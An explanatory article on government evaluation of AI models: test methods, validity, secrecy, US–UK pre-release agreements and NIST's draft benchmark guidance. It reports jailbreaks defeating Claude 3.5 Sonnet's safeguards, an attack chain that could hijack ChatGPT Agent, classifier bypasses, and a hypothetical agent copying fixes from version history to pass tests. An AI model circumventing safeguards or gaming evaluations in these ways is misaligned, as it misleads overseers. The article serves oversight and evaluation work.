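# How governments evaluate AI systems and work with outside evaluators

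## What government evaluators measure and what has to stay secret

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned test that yields evidence for a stated claim about it, for instance that a model can break into a computer network unaided, or that it will not help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Developers evaluate their own models, and since 2023 a number of governments have evaluated them too, mainly because companies have a stake in the outcome of their own tests and because governments know things about subjects like biological weapons that companies do not. Much of the work also involves outside evaluators, which are people or organisations that test a model but are neither its developer nor the government, such as universities, non-profits and specialist firms.

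### The institutions

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this work. NIST is a Department of Commerce agency that mostly writes voluntary technical guidance for companies. Its AI centre began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after Executive Order 14434 of 29 September. The order is also why recent American documents use "SI" where older ones use "AI". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page since updated, cites the order for the same change of wording at the space agency.

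Under the mandate NIST describes in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. It leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden back doors, and develops test methods with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. NIST's news list for the centre includes both assessments of particular Chinese models and guidance such as the draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

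The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed on 14 February 2025. It mainly tests AI models, and had tested over 30 by April 2026, according to the AI minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (Narayan, 2026). It also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes now use Inspect and that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have similar organisations. An international network links these institutes.

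The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which allows the Commission to request access to a model to evaluate it. China's standards committee TC260 writes methods but leaves the testing to others. It drafts the national cybersecurity standards, including the security requirements that providers of generative AI services use to check their products.

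Few of these institutions can compel a company to hand over a model. CAISSI depends on voluntary agreements. UK AISI is not a regulator, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. This gap had practical consequences that September, when, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days, and on 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models.

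People disagree about whether Britain should legislate for access, and the government itself has both moved towards a law and warned against one. In October it tabled a new clause for a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Smith objects that Britain depends on foreign models and already gets some of them late, citing research in which 7% of releases were delayed or withheld in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. By December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had told the BBC that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. The worry is reasonable, since a country with no large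 developer of its own has little to bargain with. But UK AISI lost its early access for 17 days in September and October without any such law, so Britain can't safely rely on companies' goodwill either.

### Four kinds of test

UK AISI described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay it published before changing its name. The cheapest method is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Software puts the questions to the model, and a second language model marks the answers against a rubric that experts in the field wrote. Human experts also mark some answers so that the evaluators can calibrate the automatic marker. These tests cover a lot of material quickly, but they are not much like real use, and the institute warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

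An agent task is closer to real work. Evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it act in steps. They then give it a problem, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Success is easy to score because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. If the task is too hard for current models, evaluators can give partial credit for milestones to see how close a model is to an ability it lacks. They can also read the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. These tasks measure how much a model can do by itself in an environment built to have a solution.

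In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get something harmful out of the model. They may follow the steps of a prepared scenario, such as a particular crime, or start with only a goal (the institute's example is "make a lot of money") and see how much the model will help. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a question about. However, the evaluators usually run each scenario only once, so the results are good evidence that something can happen but don't reliably show how often.

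The remaining method is a study with human participants. One group attempts a task with the model's help, and another uses only existing tools such as internet search. The difference in their performance is called uplift. Of all these tests, this one comes closest to measuring what a government wants to know about misuse. But it is slow, and organisers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they choose a harmless substitute task. How much the results reveal about misuse depends on how closely the substitute matches the real task.

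Evaluators choose tests largely by how much time and effort they take. The AI Security Institute outlined a system of tiers that would start with automated tests, with results in one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If those results suggested a relevant jump in abilities, evaluators would do manual work to draw out the system's abilities and some red-teaming. If the concern persisted, they would do full red-teaming over several weeks, perhaps with human participants. The scheme saves effort only if the automated tests don't miss what the later tiers would catch, and the institute said it is an open scientific question whether they do.

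### A biology benchmark as an example

In a hypothetical example, a government body writes 200 questions on practical laboratory biology, such as why a cell culture died or which step of a protocol to change, and a model answers 150 (75%) correctly. A minister will want to know what that score means for public safety, and there are many ways to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability or property it is said to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that people often confuse: the measurement, the evaluation that interprets it in context, and the claim based on it. For example, the measurement might be that a model correctly answered 150 of 200 laboratory troubleshooting questions, and the evaluation might be that it is good at such questions. A claim that the model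 would do about as well on 200 more questions of the same type goes only slightly beyond the measurement. A claim that it could guide a novice through a real experiment goes further, because a novice may not know what to ask and written answers don't supply manual skill. A claim that the model makes a biological attack more likely goes further still. The paper argues that the further a claim goes beyond what the evaluators measured, the more evidence it needs.

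For the biology benchmark, such evidence might include an expert check that the questions cover the whole skill and not only textbook recall, or a laboratory study in which novices do better with high-scoring models than with low-scoring ones. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a test that fails to support a broad claim may still support a modest one, so the benchmark can be useful even without this evidence. Which claims a benchmark supports also matters legally because, as they note, Article 51 of the EU AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models carry systemic risk and therefore heavier duties.

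Published benchmarks often lack a clear definition of what they measure, or evidence that they measure it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% defined the ability they were meant to test, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the ability had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about two in five benchmarks therefore had a definition that the field broadly accepts. Just over half (53.4%) came with any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately, and the sample consists of conference papers, so it leaves out most of what governments and companies build for themselves. But government evaluators draw on the same research field,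 so their tests probably share some of these weaknesses.

A result is reproducible if another team, given the same description and materials, would get the same result within the stated uncertainty. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a large stock of similar ones, the standard error of the score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), about 3 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 69% to 81%. A rival model with 156 right answers is therefore not clearly better. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from sampling the questions. To repeat the test, a second team also needs the questions and the rubric, the exact version of the model, the prompts, the settings, and the language model that did the marking. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating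 AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, that reports on model performance often lack such details.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time. Say that the public version of the model refuses 60 of the 200 questions because its safeguards treat them as dangerous, and answers 105 of the other 140 correctly. Its score is 52.5%. An attacker who defeated the safeguards would have a model that scores 75%, assuming the same success rate on all the questions. A report is close to useless if it omits whether the safeguards were on. The AI Security Institute therefore asks developers for a "helpful only" version of a model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, and for the means to train it further. Even then, a test can only show that a model reached at least a certain level, because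 a determined user might later find a better prompt.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If evaluators adjust their prompts until the model does well on the 200 questions and then report its score on those same questions, the score partly reflects how long they kept adjusting. The standard remedy is to split the set, for instance by adjusting the prompts on 50 questions and scoring the model on the other 150.

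Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores in a similar way. If a model would get half of 200 questions right by its own ability but has seen 40 of them, with answers, in training, it gets those 40 right plus half of the remaining 160. That makes 120, a score of 60% instead of 50%. Developers train on enormous quantities of text from the internet, and Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They point to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, because models did markedly worse on a fresh set of similar questions. They advise keeping some held-out test data, items that neither developers nor the public ever see.

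### What has to stay secret, and from whom

Besides the held-out questions, the developer has secrets of its own: the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), the methods behind them, and its release plans, which competitors would like to know. Agreements between the company and the government protect these. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained that its staff see only what their role requires, and that they use one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-release test.

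Evaluators also keep secrets from developers. An unreleased model normally runs on the developer's computers, so every question in the biology benchmark passes through them, and the company could keep a copy and train on it. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. It also wants to give companies enough information to trust and act on a result without revealing the full method, but it admitted that it had not yet worked out how much to share.

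Some findings are also hazardous. The developer needs to know about a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, but the prompt should stay secret from the public at least until there is a fix. The same goes for a correct answer to a question about enhancing a pathogen. The evaluator may even create a hazard, since a model it has trained further to bring out dangerous abilities can be riskier than the one it received.

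Classified knowledge is the hardest to share. Knowing what real groups have attempted and where they got stuck helps evaluators judge whether a score of 75% on a biology benchmark matters, but a government may be unable to share this with the developer or an outside evaluator. In the American scheme under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the threshold for a model's cyber abilities is classified.

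Keeping this material secret makes the results harder to reproduce. If the government body publishes its 200 questions, with the rubric and the transcripts, any competent laboratory can repeat the test and look for mistakes. But later models may then be trained on the questions, and anybody planning an attack can read the transcripts. If the body publishes only the 75%, the questions stay out of training data and the dangerous material stays secret, but everyone outside, including the company whose product the number may damage, has to take it on trust.

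An evaluator can make secret tests partly checkable by publishing twenty sample questions and holding back the rest, or by letting a second team with the right clearance repeat the work. It can also write down its method, its scoring rules and the general form of its conclusions before it receives the model, as UK AISI does. That makes it harder to pick a convenient conclusion afterwards, though an outsider who never sees the document can't confirm that the evaluator kept to it. How much to publish remains unsettled, even among the people who write the guidance. Keller and colleagues list the effect of a benchmark's public release on later testing as an open question.

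## Testing unreleased models under agreements with their developers

To test a model before its release, a government has to get it from the developer, and the US and British governments have mostly done so by asking. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) signed a partnership in April 2024 so that they could test models together. That June, Anthropic let UK AISI test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, as MeriTalk reported. On 29 August, US AISI announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, US AISI would receive major new models before and after their release, and would work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally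 binding, so either company could presumably have stopped cooperating without breaking a contract.

### The joint tests of 2024

The first model that US AISI and UK AISI tested jointly was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet ("the new Sonnet" below), which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They published a technical report on it four weeks later (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They then tested o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December, and reported on it that month (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both models are long out of date, so their scores are now of interest mainly as evidence about the method.

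Both exercises covered biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet test also covered safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and interpretation. They gave the same tasks to reference models to see whether each new model added much to what people could already use. The reference models for the new Sonnet were its predecessor from June and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. For o1, the institutes added the new Sonnet.

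In cybersecurity, US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 that experts had written privately for it. A model had ten attempts at each challenge, and the institutes counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, because a real user can often tell whether an attempt worked and try again. UK experts also graded their challenges by difficulty. "Technical non-expert" meant the level of someone such as a software engineer who knows little about security, and "apprentice" meant one to three years of professional experience.

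For AI development, US AISI took nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to improve another machine learning model. The unimproved model scores 0% and the best human result scores 100%. UK AISI had 14 families of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, and adapted just over half of them from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems.

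| Test | Institute | New Sonnet | Its best reference model | o1 | Its best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber, technical non-expert | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber, apprentice | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench | US AISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
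| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Several of these gaps amount to a single task. On Cybench, the new Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the best reference model solved 14. UK AISI's Sonnet test had only 14 apprentice-level challenges, so the difference between 36% and 29% is the difference between solving five and solving four. The Cybench result for o1 is more convincing, because o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three more. All the models faced the same 40 challenges, so this comparison is more informative than the averages, whose error bars overlap. But all three extra challenges were in cryptography, so it is hard to generalise from them.

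The table has two figures for o1 at apprentice level because the report gives 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results. Solving a whole number of the report's 13 challenges can't produce a score of 36%. o1 also scored 36% on the apprentice-level challenges in finding vulnerabilities, so somebody may have copied that figure into the wrong place. o1 ties with the new Sonnet if 46% is correct, but trails it if 36% is.

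The biology results come from US AISI alone, because UK AISI did not publish its findings for either model. US AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical laboratory biology that comes with scores from PhD-level experts. The new Sonnet did worse than the experts on DNA cloning, laboratory protocols and reading figures, and about as well on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could run Python with bioinformatics packages, and much worse when it couldn't.

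With o1, US AISI also checked whether the multiple-choice format was inflating scores. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to supply the answer, and scores generally fell. Models had probably been getting some questions right by ruling out the wrong options. But many of o1's wrong answers in the new format were off by one, such as a length of 380 where the key had 379, and the automatic marker gave no credit for these. o1's actual skill may therefore lie between its multiple-choice and open-ended scores.

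The safeguards test was the most worrying for Anthropic. UK AISI took a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) that it had developed against the old Sonnet and tried it unchanged on the new one. The new Sonnet complied with 77.8% of a sample of harmful requests from a public dataset on a single attempt, and with 97.8% in at least one of five attempts. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, but this one barely changed its accuracy on hard science questions, which was 60.1% with the jailbreak and 60.6% without it. US AISI got similar results with publicly available jailbreaks. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other public systems.

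The two reports also provide an unplanned check on reproducibility, because US AISI retested both versions of Sonnet when it tested o1. The new Sonnet's Cybench result barely changed, from 13 challenges to 14. Across the eight MLAgentBench tasks that appear in both sets of results, the new Sonnet's average fell from 58% to 49% and the old Sonnet's from 44% to 30%. For the second round, US AISI allowed more messages per attempt but capped the running time of the model's tools at two hours, where earlier attempts could in principle last ten. That may explain the fall. Still, the old Sonnet dropped 14 points although the model had not changed, and that is more than the new Sonnet's 9-point lead over its best rival in the first report, so I wouldn't read much into that lead.

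The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned against treating them as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate for release. They had access for a "limited period" and did not say how many days that was (the newer American scheme under Executive Order 14409 has a 30-day window). They spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and UK AISI tried only one kind of agent in its cyber tests, so a patient user might get more out of the models. The institutes tuned their agents mainly for Sonnet, which makes comparisons with other companies' models less reliable. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* adds that more time and resources could have changed the conclusions.

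Another problem with the o1 test was that OpenAI had supplied an early version that made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their scaffold to help it recover from these mistakes, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. On a family of tasks with deliberately unreliable tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and the new Sonnet 72%. Some of that gap may come from testing an unfinished version rather than the model OpenAI's customers received.

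### From handover to publication

A test begins when the developer chooses a version of the model to hand over. In 2024, developers supplied pre-release versions of their products, and the version of o1 that OpenAI supplied did not have all the safeguards planned for the public release. Developers now frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

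The evaluators then connect the model to their scaffold. In the 2024 tests, the scaffold sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with its next action. The scaffold carried out that action in an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record for the next round. On Cybench, this continued until the model submitted the flag or had produced 100 messages.

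Before the full run, staff tested the model on a separate development set of tasks, checked the results for signs that something was holding it back, and adjusted the prompts and tools. With o1, some problems remained after the first full run, so staff returned to the development set, made more fixes and ran the whole test again.

Cybersecurity experts from US AISI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) also read transcripts of o1 and the reference models on Cybench, and gave opinions on how hard and realistic the challenges were. In the Sonnet test, UK AISI staff gave the model hints or corrected its course on a few challenges it had failed, to find out how much human help it needed. On one challenge, the model still couldn't write working code after staff had given it the right strategy and part of the program.

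In both cases the institutes gave the developer their initial findings before release, so the findings could inform the company's decision to release the model. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the model, mentions the institutes' tests but leaves out the results. The Sonnet report appeared four weeks after the model was released, so early customers could not read the findings before using it.

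Staff at the institutes prepared the 2024 reports, but it is less clear who reviews a report before publication. NIST did not state in its announcements of the agreements whether a developer may read a draft, ask for cuts or delay a report.

### The agreements since 2024

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST did not publish a list of the changes. It gave the purpose of the agreements in 2024 as research on capabilities and safety risks, but in 2026 it emphasised national security and a clear government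 view of international competition in AI. The agreements now support testing in classified environments.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a lot for a small centre, and some were of advanced models that were still unreleased. But NIST's announcement doesn't list the models or how many each developer supplied, so outsiders can't tell which important models CAISI missed.

Other parts of the American government take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which US AISI set up in late 2024. NIST lists the first participants as experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories also joined at the start, according to one of them, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.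 The NIST centre chairs the taskforce, and evaluators from these agencies may join its tests and give feedback on them. This division of labour is sensible because the centre has the relationships with AI companies, while much of the expertise on weapons and intelligence is elsewhere in government.

Britain has its own memoranda with developers, and UK AISI added a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

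### Confidentiality in law

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a* protects companies that do research with a federal laboratory under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from a company during the work. The laboratory's director can also protect research results for up to five years, including from freedom-of-information requests, if they would have counted as trade secrets had they come from the company. An agency can authorise up to 30 years for some information, such as nuclear technology, that takes longer to reach the market.

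The rule about results fills a gap in the Freedom of Information Act, whose exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information applies only to information that the government obtained from someone else. A developer's description of its unreleased model easily fits the exemption, but a test score that government staff produced themselves fits less clearly, unless it reveals something the developer supplied.

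However, the agreements with AI developers do not appear to be CRADAs. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a slide presentation from March, seems to list memoranda of understanding for the leading developers and CRADAs for outside organisations such as METR, the research institute RAND and Carnegie Mellon University, which can give CAISI access to private benchmarks. The statute defines a CRADA by what each side contributes, not its title, so a lawyer might argue that a memorandum on joint testing qualifies. If it doesn't, a developer has to rely on the freedom-of-information exemption, any applicable rules for classified material and any separate non-disclosure agreement to keep its information confidential.

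NIST's announcements in 2024 and 2026 summarise the agreements without giving their text. They don't mention non-disclosure terms, how long access lasts, which model versions a company must provide, or whether it may keep records of tests run on its computers. Companies have good reasons to keep their model designs secret, but it's hard to see how publishing these general terms would harm them commercially.

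### What testing fixed

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described some results of the collaboration. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf on the web. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found a way to combine them with an attack on the AI model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

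UK AISI had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May of that year. When it found a weakness in a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and UK AISI tested it again. The two met about once a week, and the work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its automatic monitors. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find attacks that worked across many requests, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

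Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its classifiers, the separate systems that monitor for attempts to misuse its models. Government testers found several ways around them. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but one discovery led it to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

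Both institutes briefly backed up these accounts. NIST, in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), refers to "concrete security improvements" and directs readers to the companies' posts. The one-day repair is easy to believe because it concerns a specific flaw that CAISI had demonstrated. The claim "substantially stronger" is harder to assess because OpenAI's post gives no success rates from before and after the changes, and everyone involved had an interest in the partnership looking worthwhile.

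### Can a company choose what gets tested?

One worry about voluntary access is that a company can decide which model to offer, in what condition and for how long. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the June 2024 model, inferred from omissions in Anthropic's documentation that UK AISI had received only the shallowest access. It argued that an evaluator with such access could easily miss dangerous abilities that users would later find with more time and better techniques. The o1 test gives the worry some support, because the institutes had to test an early, faulty version and OpenAI then released a different one.

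The companies reply that cooperation gives evaluators much more than they could get from a public interface. By 2025 OpenAI was giving the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) models without certain safeguards, prototypes of its defences, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its automatic monitors. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then work up to harder ones. It also showed them how its classifiers scored their attempts. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI confirms that it received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and calls this access necessary for the work.

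This is a good answer to the complaint about shallow access, at least for these two companies in 2025. An outsider with an ordinary account would have found less, and OpenAI might have banned them before they finished. The deep access complicates the results, because some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for a real attacker to find, but a company that wants to repair its safeguards is better off knowing about them.

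The access that two companies gave to particular systems doesn't answer the complaint about selection, because we learn nothing from it about the systems they kept back or about companies that offered less. Governments can limit the problem by testing models again after release, when anyone can use them, and the American agreements provide for this. Before release, and for models used only internally, the company still largely chooses what gets tested. A legal right to demand access would help, but a company forced to comply might hand over little more than the model, without the weekly meetings and custom versions that made the 2025 work productive. An easier improvement would be for the institutes to publish, some months after each release, which version they received, how long they had it, and what they asked for and didn't get.

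## NIST's draft guidelines for benchmarks and for uplift studies

The joint tests of 2024 showed how much a score can depend on details such as a time limit or an automatic marker. On 30 January 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as draft guidance on handling these details. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and draw on CAISI's tests with American AI companies. They are mainly for technical staff who build, deploy or test AI systems, though CAISI hopes they will also help people who only read evaluation reports, such as procurement officers.

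The draft covers only automated benchmarks, including those for agents. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Kristen Smith, 2026), CAISI thinks these work best when tasks are structured, checkable and stable over time, and less well when success is subjective or a person works alongside the model.

The draft has nine practices in three groups. To see how they apply, suppose a government agency uses an AI agent to repair security flaws in its software and wants to know whether to switch to a newly released model.

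### Deciding what to measure

Under practice 1.1, evaluators first define their objective by writing down how they will use the results and which ability they want to measure. This protects construct validity, because an evaluator who hasn't said what a score means can choose a flattering meaning after seeing it. The agency writes that it will use the results to decide whether to switch models, and that it wants to measure how well a model repairs a known flaw in a small program, given a description of the flaw and no human help. Finding flaws is a different skill, so the agency excludes it. The final report should include all of this.

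The objective also determines whether the evaluator should focus on average or extreme behaviour. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from Princeton University researchers, notes that CAISI lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. For the agency, a repair that breaks the payroll system is much worse than a failed repair, so it counts damaging repairs separately.

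Under Practice 1.2, on choosing benchmarks, evaluators document what each candidate measures, and whether it measures the target ability directly or only something related to it. The agency chooses a set of 100 real flaws over a cheap multiple-choice quiz on secure programming, because a model may answer a quiz question correctly and still write a bad repair. For each flaw, the agent has to produce a repaired program that passes tests it can't see. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend that a benchmark measure the chosen ability and nothing else. If the agency also failed any repair that came in the wrong file format, it would partly be measuring how well models follow formatting instructions.

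This practice also covers contamination. Programmers usually publish their fixes to open-source software, so the answers may be in a model's training data. The agency therefore takes 50 flaws from public projects and 50 from its own private software. If the new model's lead is much bigger on the public half, contamination is one likely reason. The agency should report where the tasks came from, when the answers became public and how the models did on each half.

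### Setting up and running the test

The evaluation protocol is the procedures for a test, including the prompts, tools, limits and scoring. Practice 2.1 lists four principles for designing it: comparability between models, external validity (whether results carry over to real use), cost control, and performance optimisation, which is NIST's term for elicitation. These often conflict. The agency's staff have spent a year adjusting their prompt to the old model, and the new one may need different instructions, so giving both models the same prompt may be unfair. The agency keeps the tasks, tools and scoring identical, and gives its staff two days per model to improve the prompt using 20 separate practice flaws.

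For agents, the protocol also includes the scaffold, the budget and the rule for when to stop. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a small group that works on AI credentials, praises the draft's coverage of these settings. The agency allows five attempts at each flaw, with two hours and $10 for each attempt. It has to report these limits for anyone to reproduce the result, since a change in limits may explain why the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell between the two 2024 rounds.

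According to Smith, CAISI treats internet access as an especially important decision because a model can search for the answers. The agency's programmers use the web every day, so a test without it is less realistic, but the repairs for half the flaws are online. The agency therefore blocks the internet and supplies an offline copy of the programming manuals, giving up some external validity to keep the score meaningful. It also repeats 20 tasks with reworded instructions to see how sensitive the results are to phrasing.

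Practices 2.2 and 2.3 cover writing the test code, running it and tracking the results, mostly to make the results reproducible. Two teams can follow the same written description and get different scores if one team's code cuts off long answers and the other's doesn't. The agency saves the code under a version number and logs the exact model version, date and settings with every attempt, so that if a score changes later, staff can find out what else changed. The report should identify the versions of the code and the models, and ideally link to the code.

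Practice 2.4 is debugging, which means looking for faults in the test that make a score wrong. The new model scores 68% in the agency's first run. Then a reviewer notices that the agent copied the original programmer's repair from a program's version history. It did this in 30 of its 500 attempts, and the automatic scoring counted all 30 as successes because the repairs worked.

A few spot checks could have missed this. If staff had read 25 of the 500 transcripts at random, they would have had about a one in five chance of seeing none of the 30. CAISI had the same problem on a larger scale, with too many transcripts for its staff to read. NIST describes how CAISI built a system in Inspect that uses language models to read each transcript and score it for cheating, using a rubric of known risks for that benchmark. NIST also encourages other evaluators to share their review methods when they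 report results on agents. This is good advice because readers need to know how thoroughly evaluators looked for cheating to judge a claim that they found none.

The agency deletes the version histories and reruns the whole test on both models. The new model now scores 62% and the old one 50%. In its report, the agency should mention the discarded run and explain why it was discarded.

### From a score to a claim

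In Practice 3.1, on statistical analysis, CAISI distinguishes two sources of random variation. A model may give different answers to the same task, and a different sample of tasks would have given a different score. More attempts at each task reduce the first kind of variation but not the second.

The agency therefore averages the five attempts at each flaw, then calculates the difference between the two models on each flaw. The average difference is 12 percentage points. If the differences have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error is 40 / √100 = 4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 20 points. If the agency had ignored the pairing and treated its 500 attempts as 500 separate flaws, the interval would have been about 6 points either side instead of 8, making the result look more certain than it is. CAISI also warns that prompt format can shift scores in ways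 that such an interval doesn't cover. For harder cases, a separate report, NIST AI 800-3, describes a statistical model that often measures the uncertainty more precisely.

Under practice 3.2, evaluators share the test's details and data so that others can check it. CAISI suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as the averages, and calls releasing transcripts an emerging practice. The agency can easily do both for its 50 public flaws. The transcripts for the private half would show attackers how the agency's software works, so the agency publishes only the total for that half and lets a second government team check the rest. The report should say what the agency withheld and why.

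Practice 3.3, reporting qualified claims, addresses the last threat to validity, which is overstating what a sound measurement shows. "The new model is better at cybersecurity" is a far broader claim than this test supports. A defensible version would be: "The new model repaired 62% of 100 known flaws in small programs and the old model repaired 50%, a difference of 12 points (95% interval 4 to 20), with no internet access and a limit of two hours and $10 per attempt. We did not test whether either model can find flaws or repair large programs." That is enough for the agency's decision, unless the separate count of damaging repairs favors the old model.

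### What the commenters wanted

CAISI took comments until 31 March 2026. It did not plan to publish them, but some of the senders did.

The researchers at Princeton University wanted NIST to treat reliability as an objective alongside capability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in over 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures of reliability. These covered whether an agent behaves the same way each time, handles small changes such as a reworded request, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability barely improved. The researchers, who had run each task five times, asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

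A simple calculation illustrates their main point. Suppose two agents each average 70% on 100 tasks. The first solves the same 70 tasks every time, while the second has a 70% chance of solving each task. A single run wouldn't show the difference. But the first agent would solve 70 tasks in all five of five runs, and the second only about 17, because 0.7⁵ is 0.168. A company could safely give the first agent those 70 tasks and keep the other 30 for its staff. It couldn't divide the work this way with the second agent, because it wouldn't know which tasks the agent would fail on a given day.

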